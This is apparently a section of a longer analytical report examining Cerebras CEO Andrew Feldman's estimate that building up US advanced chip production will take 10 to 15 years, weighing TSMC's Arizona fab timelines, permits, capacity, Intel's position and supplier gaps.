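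The word fits volume much better. Pat Gelsinger, a former chief executive of Intel, measures the American comeback by volume. In Fox Business' *Former Intel CEO warns US chip comeback still has long way*, he said the number of wafers made in America is "the only thing that matters". This simple measure counts a wafer in full even if it has to go to Asia for packaging before anyone can use it.

Contrary Research's *Building an American TSMC* argues for the third meaning. It says that relying on one company and one island endangers national security, and concludes that America needs its own TSMC. Feldman also thinks the US relies too much on TSMC, but he wants TSMC to build more fabs in the US. That would make the US less dependent on Taiwan but more dependent on TSMC.

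A complete chain is the most demanding of the four, and it fits both his timescale and his mention of supply chains. It is also where federal support has been weakest. In ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, Kim, former chief economist of the office that handed out federal chip subsidies, named conventional packaging and materials as areas the office could not fully cover. Large fabs could claim a tax credit worth 25% of their investment, so the office only had to add 5% to 15%. Materials producers didn't qualify for the credit, and to support them the office would have had to pay around 40% of their costs.

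Feldman therefore probably meant that it would take 10 to 15 years to build up advanced chip production in the US, along with the suppliers it needs. He didn't say how much production would be enough, so nobody could say when his prediction had come true or failed.

### His reasoning

Feldman explained his view more fully to the podcast host Harry Stebbings in 20VC's *Cerebras CEO on the Future of Data Centres, Token Costs and Memory* (2026), published on 26 May. One of the topics was what the US must change "to build a strategic asset in chips". Huxiu's *AI数据中心永远不够用？* (2026) has a summary of his answer in Chinese, so the wording below is not his own. The argument has three premises:

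1. When the US let chip manufacturing leave, it lost the surrounding suppliers as well as the fabs.
2. American policy has been inconsistent for a long time.
3. Infrastructure is hard to build in the US. His remedy implies that local rules are a large part of the reason.

He concluded that the fabs now going up in the US are far from enough and that the country needs to move faster.

The first premise best explains why the job would take so long. A fab needs a steady supply of pure chemicals, gases, spare parts and trained people. Suppliers hesitate to build a plant for a single fab, and a fab costs more to run without suppliers nearby, so suppliers and chipmakers each have a reason to wait for the other.

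Arizona's experience supports Feldman's point about skills. Ian O'Grady, an adviser to the state's governor, said in ChinaTalk's *Arizona's Abundance Playbook* that foreign workers had to help install machines from ASML, the Dutch company whose equipment prints circuits on wafers. Apprenticeships in the pipe and electrical trades also had waits of a year or two.

Feldman's premise about policy is harder to judge. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing subsidies, $13 billion for research and training, and the tax credit, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Dan Kim and Hassan Khan About CHIPS*. The credit has since risen from 25% to 35% under a different president. That part of policy has been steadier than he suggests, although a few years of consistency don't make up for the decades in which the industry moved away.

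Another of Feldman's remarks to 20VC may help explain his estimate of 10 to 15 years. He said a memory chip company can't add a little capacity at a time. It has to build a $40 billion factory, which takes five years. If suppliers wait for the first fabs to open and later fabs wait for the suppliers, two or three rounds of building would take 10 to 15 years, though Feldman didn't present his estimate this way.

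### A 20-year exemption for TSMC

Feldman proposes exempting TSMC's American fabs from local rules for 20 years and letting the company build to the same standards as in Taiwan.

TSMC has found the rules a burden. In January 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described hiring experts to deal with local government in Arizona. "We ended up establishing 18,000 rules, which cost us $35 million," he said, according to TechPowerUp. That is little more than 0.1% of the price of a leading-edge fab, which is $25 billion to $30 billion according to *Cerebras Couldn't Exist Without TSMC*, an essay from the investment firm Good AI. If the rules are a serious obstacle, it must be because of the delay. Wei's phrasing also suggests that some of the rules didn't exist until TSMC helped to establish them, in which case an exemption from existing rules would not have spared the company that work.

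A federal rule came closest to stopping the Arizona fabs. The area around Phoenix exceeds the federal limit for ozone, and under the Clean Air Act a large new plant there has to offset its emissions with cuts elsewhere in the area. O'Grady said that 80% of the ozone comes from outside, which leaves few local emissions to cut. The city helped create the necessary offset credits by converting buses and airport baggage carts. At one point in 2024, O'Grady wasn't sure how the state could get permits for several fabs.

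This supports Feldman's complaint that regulation slows building, but it undermines his remedy. The county issues the permits under federal law, so an exemption from local rules would not solve the problem. Congress would have to change the Clean Air Act or make an exception to it.

The main objection to any such exemption is that the rules protect people who live and work near the fabs. Even O'Grady, whose job was to get the fabs built, called the Clean Air Act "probably the most important public health legislation we've had". Fabs emit pollutants that help form ozone, and residents of an area already over the limit would breathe that ozone for 20 years. The state also oversees safety on the building site, where about 10,000 people work on a typical day.

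Feldman could reply that he isn't proposing to do without standards, since Taiwan has its own. But Taiwanese inspectors have no authority in Arizona, so TSMC would in practice supervise itself unless American officials enforced Taiwan's rules.

In the same interview, Feldman gave quite different advice about data centres. He said the industry had been wrong to be secretive, and that most communities would accept a data centre if its owner was open about pollution and jobs and paid for the infrastructure. He even saw some value in permit delays, which he compared to the traffic lights that control entry to a motorway. "You put meters on a freeway because it makes traffic smoother," he said, according to Podcast Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman on the Future of Data Centres* (2026). Chipmakers could try the same openness, which would leave residents with a say in what gets built, while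 a 20-year exemption would take much of that say away.

Local rules are also not the only thing that has slowed American fabs. In a speech quoted in SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs a Success*, TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, blamed cost, people and culture for the troubles of the company's earlier US fab. In Arizona, the governor's office feared a strike in 2023 and spent months negotiating an agreement between the workers, the contractors and TSMC, which they reached that December. Some of the workers' demands were simple, such as more refrigerators and portable toilets.

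An exemption would not have addressed any of this, and it would not bring back the lost suppliers, who would need their own sites and permits. O'Grady expects later fabs to be easier now that the state has a way to get them through the permit process, though each one will need new emission offsets.

### Feldman as a customer of TSMC

Feldman knows the problem firsthand because Cerebras relies on TSMC for every wafer. Cerebras buys nearly all its components and manufacturing by individual purchase order, often negotiating the price each time. In the prospectus, it warned that TSMC could cut deliveries at short notice or raise its prices. Larger customers might persuade suppliers to give them capacity that Cerebras needs, and some competitors may have contracts that require suppliers to serve them first.

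Taiwan's location adds to the risk. Cerebras listed earthquakes, typhoons, water shortages and military conflict among the events that could interrupt its supply. Such an event might legally excuse a supplier from delivering while Cerebras still had to meet its own commitments to customers. Cerebras could therefore lose the OpenAI contract as well as its wafers in a long interruption in Taiwan.

Cerebras avoids the memory shortage by building memory into its chips, but this also makes it more dependent on TSMC. Feldman told 20VC that TSMC makes this memory together with the computing circuits, so both come from the same fabs.

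### Why the chip is hard to move

Moving any advanced chip to another foundry means redesigning much of it, because each foundry has its own process, and a chip that fills a wafer is even harder to move.

One reason is the wiring across the gaps between the 84 areas that TSMC prints on each wafer. There are more than a million of these wires, according to *Cerebras Couldn't Exist Without TSMC*. Another foundry would have to develop the extra steps for a single customer.

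Flaws are also a bigger problem at a new fab. A maker of ordinary chips can throw away the bad ones and sell the rest of the wafer, but Cerebras would have nothing to sell from a wafer with more flaws than the spare blocks could cover.

Packaging is another obstacle to switching chipmakers. The finished processor takes 23 kilowatts of power through its face while water cools its back, and it needs a special material to cope with its parts expanding as they heat up. In its essay, Good AI counts this among the inventions that can't transfer from TSMC to Samsung, Intel or any other chipmaker. That is probably too strong, since Cerebras does the final packaging itself in Sunnyvale and could presumably keep doing so. Good AI also has a reason to stress the point, because it invests on the theory that close ties to a foundry protect a company from competitors. Cerebras was more cautious in the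 prospectus, writing that the new processes a switch would require "may be expensive and increase production time", so a move would be slow and costly but not impossible.

Patrick Dugan, an AI researcher, suggested avoiding the problem by using older technology. In an opinion piece for the Daily Caller News Foundation, *Can Uncle Sam Finally Take The AI Chip Crown?*, he argued that American companies such as SkyWater and GlobalFoundries could make fast AI chips with circuits much larger than TSMC's. This might work for the small models on cheap home computers that Dugan had in mind, but it would suit Cerebras badly. Larger circuits would leave room for less memory on the wafer, and the chip gets its speed from that memory.

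In its risk factors, Cerebras described no plan to have wafers made in the United States. Its newest machine, the CS-4, unveiled in August 2026, still uses TSMC's 5-nanometre process, according to Sacra's *Cerebras Systems*. The tenfold increase in manufacturing that Feldman wanted for 2026 seems to refer mainly to assembling machines, not making wafers.

Cerebras could move production to a TSMC fab in Arizona more easily than to another company's fab, because TSMC already knows the process. TSMC would still have to set up the special steps there for a fairly small customer. Cerebras could benefit from Feldman's remedy even if its wafers stayed in Taiwan, because larger customers might move their orders to Arizona and free up space in the Taiwanese fabs. Feldman therefore has a commercial interest in faster construction, and Cerebras would bear none of the pollution or safety risks of an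 exemption.

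## How the 15-year estimate compares with the evidence

Feldman estimated that catching up would take 10 to 15 years, or until 2036 to 2041. How well that fits the evidence depends on which kind of catching up he meant. Intel and TSMC already make advanced chips in Arizona, but a complete American supply chain may never exist.

### Leading-edge chips on US soil

Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a length, such as 3 nanometres, though that length no longer matches any particular part of the chip. TSMC's newest generation in volume production is 2 nanometres, which has a later variant called A16. The next generation, A14, is due in 2028.

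TSMC's first Arizona fab has made 4-nanometre chips in high volume since the last quarter of 2024. Chief executive C.C. Wei said on the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the fab's defect rate was almost equal to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. The fab is making more than 100 million chips for Apple in 2026, for products including iPhones, iPads and watches, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). 4-nanometre chips are advanced, but TSMC has since introduced two newer generations in Taiwan.

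Intel is closer to the leading edge. It put its newest process, 18A, into mass production in Arizona in the autumn of 2025, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. By Intel's naming, 18A is in the same class as TSMC's 2-nanometre process. If the goal is only to make some leading-edge chips in America, Intel reached it about seven months before Feldman spoke.

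TSMC's later Arizona plants are at very different stages:

| TSMC plant in Arizona | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | Making 4-nanometre chips | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | Installing tools for 3 nanometres | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | Under construction, for 2 nanometres and A16 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | Early construction | No date |
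| Fifth fab | Groundbreaking on 4 December | No date |
| First advanced packaging plant | Early construction | Opening by 2029 |

The date for the second fab comes from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of TSMC's October results call. The date for the packaging plant comes from Brown's *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (2026).

TSMC began making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan in late 2022, so the second Arizona fab will start nearly five years behind. TSMC started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in the last quarter of 2025, so the third Arizona fab would also be five years behind if it started at the end of 2030. But Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third fab will receive its first tools in September 2027. The second fab is expected to take at most a year to go from first tools to volume production. At that speed, the third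 would start by September 2028, less than three years after Taiwan.

Arizona is likely to remain somewhat behind Taiwan, because TSMC chooses to start each new process in Taiwan. Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the newest process needs to be close to the company's research and development teams. If catching up means getting each new process at the same time as Taiwan, TSMC has no plan for Arizona to catch up, in 15 years or at any other time. Many customers can accept this lag. Cerebras, for example, still uses a 5-nanometre process, which is older than the one already running in Arizona.

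### Why a fab takes years

Wei told analysts in April that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output. Some stages of the work overlap.

In January 2026, TSMC was still applying for permits for its fourth Arizona fab and first packaging plant. By late April, it had started early construction on both, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Permits therefore delayed the start by only a few months, although air-quality rules caused more difficulty for the first fabs on the site.

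A chip factory takes longer to build than an ordinary factory because the production area has to be almost free of dust and vibration and needs its own supplies of very pure water and gases.

**Tool installation** can begin only when the building is ready, and it sometimes begins months later. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 but planned to move in the first tools in the last quarter of 2026. Permits and construction don't explain this gap of at least nine months. TSMC has said that equipment is in short supply and that its schedules depend on customer demand, so either could be the reason.

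The next step is **raising the yield**, the share of chips on each wafer that work. Engineers repeatedly run test wafers, look for the causes of flaws and adjust the machines. GeekRadar noted that each customer also has to check that its design works on the new production line. The completion of a building is therefore a poor guide to how many chips are ready to ship.

Staff need training before the yield can rise, and the workforce is growing quickly. TSMC expects its first three Arizona fabs to create 6,000 direct jobs. The whole site will eventually need more than 18,000 employees, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026).

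TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Arizona* says TSMC's first Arizona fab took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, compared with about two in Taiwan. The Arizona figure can't be the building time. TSMC chose the site in 2020 and reached volume production in late 2024, so nearly five years is roughly the time from the announcement to production. Chen wrote in July 2026 that construction had been going on for five years, which means it began around the middle of 2021.

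| | First Arizona fab | A14 fab in Taichung, Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Construction starts | About mid-2021 | November 2025 |
| Volume production | Last quarter of 2024 | 2028 (planned) |
| Time between them | About three and a half years | Two to three years |

The Taiwanese dates come from AnySilicon's *TSMC to Break Ground on 1.4nm “A14” Fab on November 5* (2025) and TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. By these dates, building in Arizona took about a year longer than in Taiwan. The comparison makes Arizona look slightly better than it should, because the Arizona fab copied a process that already worked, while the Taichung fab has to start up a completely new one.

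Comparing announcement dates would make the difference look much larger. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC announced another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half later. In April it had announced a different Tainan fab for the first half of 2027, barely a year ahead. Since Wei says a fab takes at least two years to build, TSMC must have started that one well before telling investors. In the US, where governments and customers want early promises, it announces projects long before they are ready.

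A single fab in America thus takes four or five years to go from announcement to volume production, much less than Feldman's estimate of 10 to 15. His estimate makes sense only if the country needs many fabs, or things that fabs alone can't provide.

### Enough capacity for American demand

*Chips for America* (Yung and Harrison, 2025), an essay that calls for an American TSMC, reports that the US share of world chip production fell from 37% in 1990 to 8% in 2024. If the US regained its share at the same rate, it would have about 21% after 15 years, still far below its 1990 level.

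Those shares include simple, older chips for cars and appliances. For the most advanced chips, Yung and Harrison put Taiwan's share at about 92%, leaving about 8% for the US and everyone else.

TSMC expects a much larger share of its production to be in America once its Arizona site is complete, with about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips there. When an analyst asked in January when that would happen, Wei gave no date. The forecast depends on TSMC building everything it has planned, and it excludes Intel's output, which would add to the American total. If TSMC kept 92% of the world market, 30% of its capacity would be about 28% of the world's.

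Whether making 30% of TSMC's most advanced chips in Arizona would meet US demand depends on how that demand is defined. American companies design most of the chips that TSMC makes for AI, but many of those chips end up in products and data centres abroad. If American companies bought two thirds of TSMC's most advanced output, a 30% share in Arizona would cover less than half of their orders. It would come closer to meeting demand in an emergency in which the US supplied only its armed forces, its power grid and other essential users.

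TSMC wants a Gigafab cluster in Arizona, which it defines as a group of fabs that can process more than 100,000 wafers a month. Current output is a small part of that. If Apple's 100 million chips average 100 square millimetres, a wafer yields about 600 good ones, and Apple's order takes roughly 14,000 wafers a month. The fab's total output is higher because it also has other customers, including AMD.

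Demand is also growing fast. In January TSMC forecast that its revenue from AI processors would grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year from 2024 to 2029. At 55% a year, it would be about nine times as large after five years. In July Wei said that growth now looked even stronger. Capacity that would have been enough in 2024 could fall far short by the time it is built.

Plans to build chip plants in the United States have grown too. TSMC added $100 billion in July 2026, bringing its planned Arizona investment to $265 billion. President Trump gave the figure as $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC confirmed afterwards that it was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reported. The $265 billion is for 12 plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). TSMC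 had already planned six fabs and two packaging plants, and the new money adds four more plants, each of which could be a fab or a packaging plant.

Wei told analysts in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that he had a plan for the extra plants but no firm schedule. The finish date of the last one can still be estimated. By December 2026, TSMC had started work on six of the 12 plants, three of them that year. By Wei's figures, building and ramping up each plant takes three to five years.

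| Plants started each year from 2027 | Last plant started | Last plant at full output |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 2028 | 2031 to 2033 |
| Two | 2029 | 2032 to 2034 |
| One | 2032 | 2035 to 2037 |

Only the slowest of these schedules reaches Feldman's range of 2036 to 2041, so 15 years looks too long for the plants already announced. It could easily be too short for supplying all the chips that American companies buy, because TSMC would have to build well beyond its present plan while demand kept rising.

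TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where 张 reports that it plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next few years, compared with five or six abroad. The plants abroad would be about 30% of the total, but some would be outside the US, so Arizona's share of new plants is for now below the 30% of capacity that TSMC has in mind for it.

### An American company level with TSMC

Intel is the only American-owned company that makes leading-edge chips in the US. Samsung is developing a large fab in Taylor, Texas, which adds to American capacity, but the company is South Korean.

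Intel may already be close to TSMC in process technology, since its 18A and TSMC's 2-nanometre processes went into mass production within months of each other. But it has lacked outside customers. In January 2026 its former chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, told Fox Business that chip designers such as Nvidia and AMD still had to commit to manufacturing in the US, particularly at Intel. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that several American companies were now in contact with Intel and Samsung about manufacturing.

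New customers would take years to make a difference. Wei said in January that a chip designer needs two to three years to learn to use an advanced process fully, then one to two years to increase production. On that schedule, a company that chose Intel in the middle of 2026 would get large volumes between 2029 and 2031. In July he quoted a customer as saying that changing chipmakers is nothing like buying milk from a different shop. Wei benefits if customers believe this, but Cerebras described much the same difficulty to its investors.

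Intel also has to keep up with later processes. Wei says that developing a process, building the capacity and ramping up production now takes five to seven years. TSMC has been introducing a new generation about every three years. A rival that began work in 2026 would be ready between 2031 and 2033, three to five years after A14. If it needed two new processes to catch up and developed them one after the other, it would take 10 to 14 years. That is close to Feldman's estimate, though nothing suggests that he worked it out this way. Chipmakers usually develop several generations at once, which would shorten the total.

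Government money helps, but TSMC's spending is a lot to match. The US government took a stake of nearly 10% in Intel in August 2025. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on plants and equipment in 2026 alone, more than the $39 billion Congress set aside for manufacturing subsidies in 2022. From 2021 to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on plants and equipment and $30 billion on research. Wei argues that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more than government money, and Intel's long struggle to win customers supports his view.

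Another American-owned chipmaker could still appear. Elon Musk plans a large chip plant called Terafab, and in October Wei said TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of the plant's capacity. He insisted that TSMC would have to run any such factory. That arrangement would put more fabs in America but leave the know-how with TSMC.

Fifteen years is neither clearly too long nor too short for this goal. Yung and Harrison, who consider Intel the only realistic choice, describe problems with its culture and customer relations, and no one can reliably predict how long those will take to solve.

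### Packaging, tools and materials

An advanced AI processor usually consists of several pieces of silicon. Advanced packaging joins them to each other and to memory, and it needs its own factories. TSMC started preliminary work on its first Arizona packaging plant in 2026 and plans to open it by 2029. By then, its first fab there will have been making wafers for about four years or more.

Packaging is also scarce worldwide. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". He welcomed competition from Intel's packaging method, EMIB, because customers who package their chips elsewhere can still buy more wafers from TSMC.

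Much of the new packaging capacity will be in Taiwan. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning the sugarcane fields of Taibao, a city of about 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. A single plant in Arizona by 2029 would reduce America's dependence on Asia for advanced packaging but would not come close to ending it.

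The machines inside a fab come from several countries. TSMC lists six long-standing suppliers of tools for its Arizona site: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA from the US, ASML and ASM from the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron from Japan. American companies are strong in this field, but only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits.

No country, including Taiwan, makes every tool and chemical its fabs need. If Feldman meant that the US should, 15 years would be far too short, and the attempt would be wasteful. A more sensible goal is for the US to have enough nearby suppliers to keep its fabs running through a long interruption in supplies from Asia. Ten to 15 years is plausible for that, because suppliers tend to follow fabs to new locations, and the largest group of US fabs will probably not be finished until the 2030s.

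Government policy has begun to focus more on suppliers. Under a trade deal that the US and Taiwan announced in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion directly in the US. The Commerce Department says a further $250 billion of Taiwanese investment is meant to bring over "other critical elements of the semiconductor supply chain". Its July announcement gives no deadline for either sum and doesn't list the suppliers. According to the announcement, TSMC's extra $100 billion resulted from the deal, so some of the promised money may be for plants that TSMC has already announced.

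### Other forecasts

Feldman is unusual in giving a number of years at all:

| Who | What the forecast concerns | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Feldman, May 2026 | Expanding advanced production, probably with its suppliers | 10 to 15 years |
| Gelsinger, January 2026 | Wafers made in the US | "It doesn't come back quickly" |
| TSMC, January 2026 | Its own most advanced capacity | About 30% in Arizona, no date |
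| Commerce Department, July 2026 | TSMC plants on US soil | 12 plants, no date |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia, December 2026 | Advanced production on US soil | TSMC's expansion will bring it, no date |
| Yung and Harrison, September 2025 | A US-owned leader | Possible only through Intel, no date |

Gelsinger's view is the closest to Feldman's. He told Fox Business that chip manufacturing took decades to move to Asia. That is a reason to expect a slow return, but not a very strong one, because the industry left gradually and for commercial reasons, while governments and large customers are now pushing it to come back. Gelsinger also spent years trying to rebuild Intel's factories, so he knows the obstacles well but has reason to stress how hard the job was.

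Huang and the Commerce Department made their statements to celebrate new investments, and neither tried to say when the US would have enough capacity. Huang, whose company depends on TSMC for its chips, spoke of jobs and national security at the groundbreaking, Evertiq reported.

TSMC's forecasts are the most useful because the company controls the schedule and has to answer to investors if it misleads them. But they only cover when particular fabs should start, so they don't predict when America will have caught up.

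### Reasons 15 years may be too long

The best argument against Feldman's 15-year estimate is that TSMC may have already done the hardest part, which was learning to build and run an advanced fab in Arizona. Its first fab there now has yields close to Taiwan's, and later fabs can share its staff, suppliers and experience with permits. TSMC also owns about 2,000 acres across two sites in Phoenix, so it doesn't need to look for land there.

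In January 2026 TSMC moved the start of volume production at its second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed for it, according to Focus Taiwan. In October it narrowed that to the third quarter. A gain of a year is small compared with the 15-year estimate, but a few years earlier the news from Arizona was usually of large delays. TSMC is also considering sites in Texas.

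TSMC's planned investment has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $65 billion, then $165 billion and now $265 billion. A promise to invest is weaker evidence than a factory, particularly when a government has asked for the promise in trade talks. Still, TSMC has followed its recent announcements with construction, and its customers want the chips.

Subsidies and tariffs both encourage companies to make chips in the United States. The 35% federal tax credit pays for a large part of each new fab. A tariff on imported chips would narrow Arizona's cost disadvantage by making chips from Taiwan more expensive. *TSMC speeds up Phoenix chip expansion* describes the trade deal's $250 billion of chip investment as a requirement, which gives Taiwanese companies another reason to build. But tariffs can also raise the price of imported tools and materials, and in January TSMC listed tariff policy among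 the risks to its business. A company planning a factory that will run for 20 years also can't be sure that a tariff will last.

### Reasons it may be too short

Cost is the most persistent problem. TSMC's fabs outside Taiwan are reducing its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026, according to 张, or roughly $3.5 billion on expected revenue of about $176 billion. The company expects the effect to grow to three or four points over the next few years as more American fabs start up. With a gross margin of about 66%, TSMC can easily afford this while demand is strong, but it would have less reason to accept the cost in a downturn.

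The Arizona business's profits have been erratic. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that they fell from NT$4.2 billion (about $140 million) to NT$41 million (just over $1 million) in the third quarter of 2025. Chen reported in July 2026 that the first fab was again contributing to profits. New fabs will probably keep profits uneven, because TSMC has to pay for buildings and tools before they bring in revenue.

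TSMC has also kept the right to slow down. Asked twice in July for a timetable for the extra $100 billion, Wei said both times it would depend on the market and customers' needs. He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he couldn't rule out a dip. Even the earlier plan for $165 billion stretched beyond 2030. If AI spending fell sharply, the most likely result would be a long delay to the six of the 12 plants that TSMC hasn't started.
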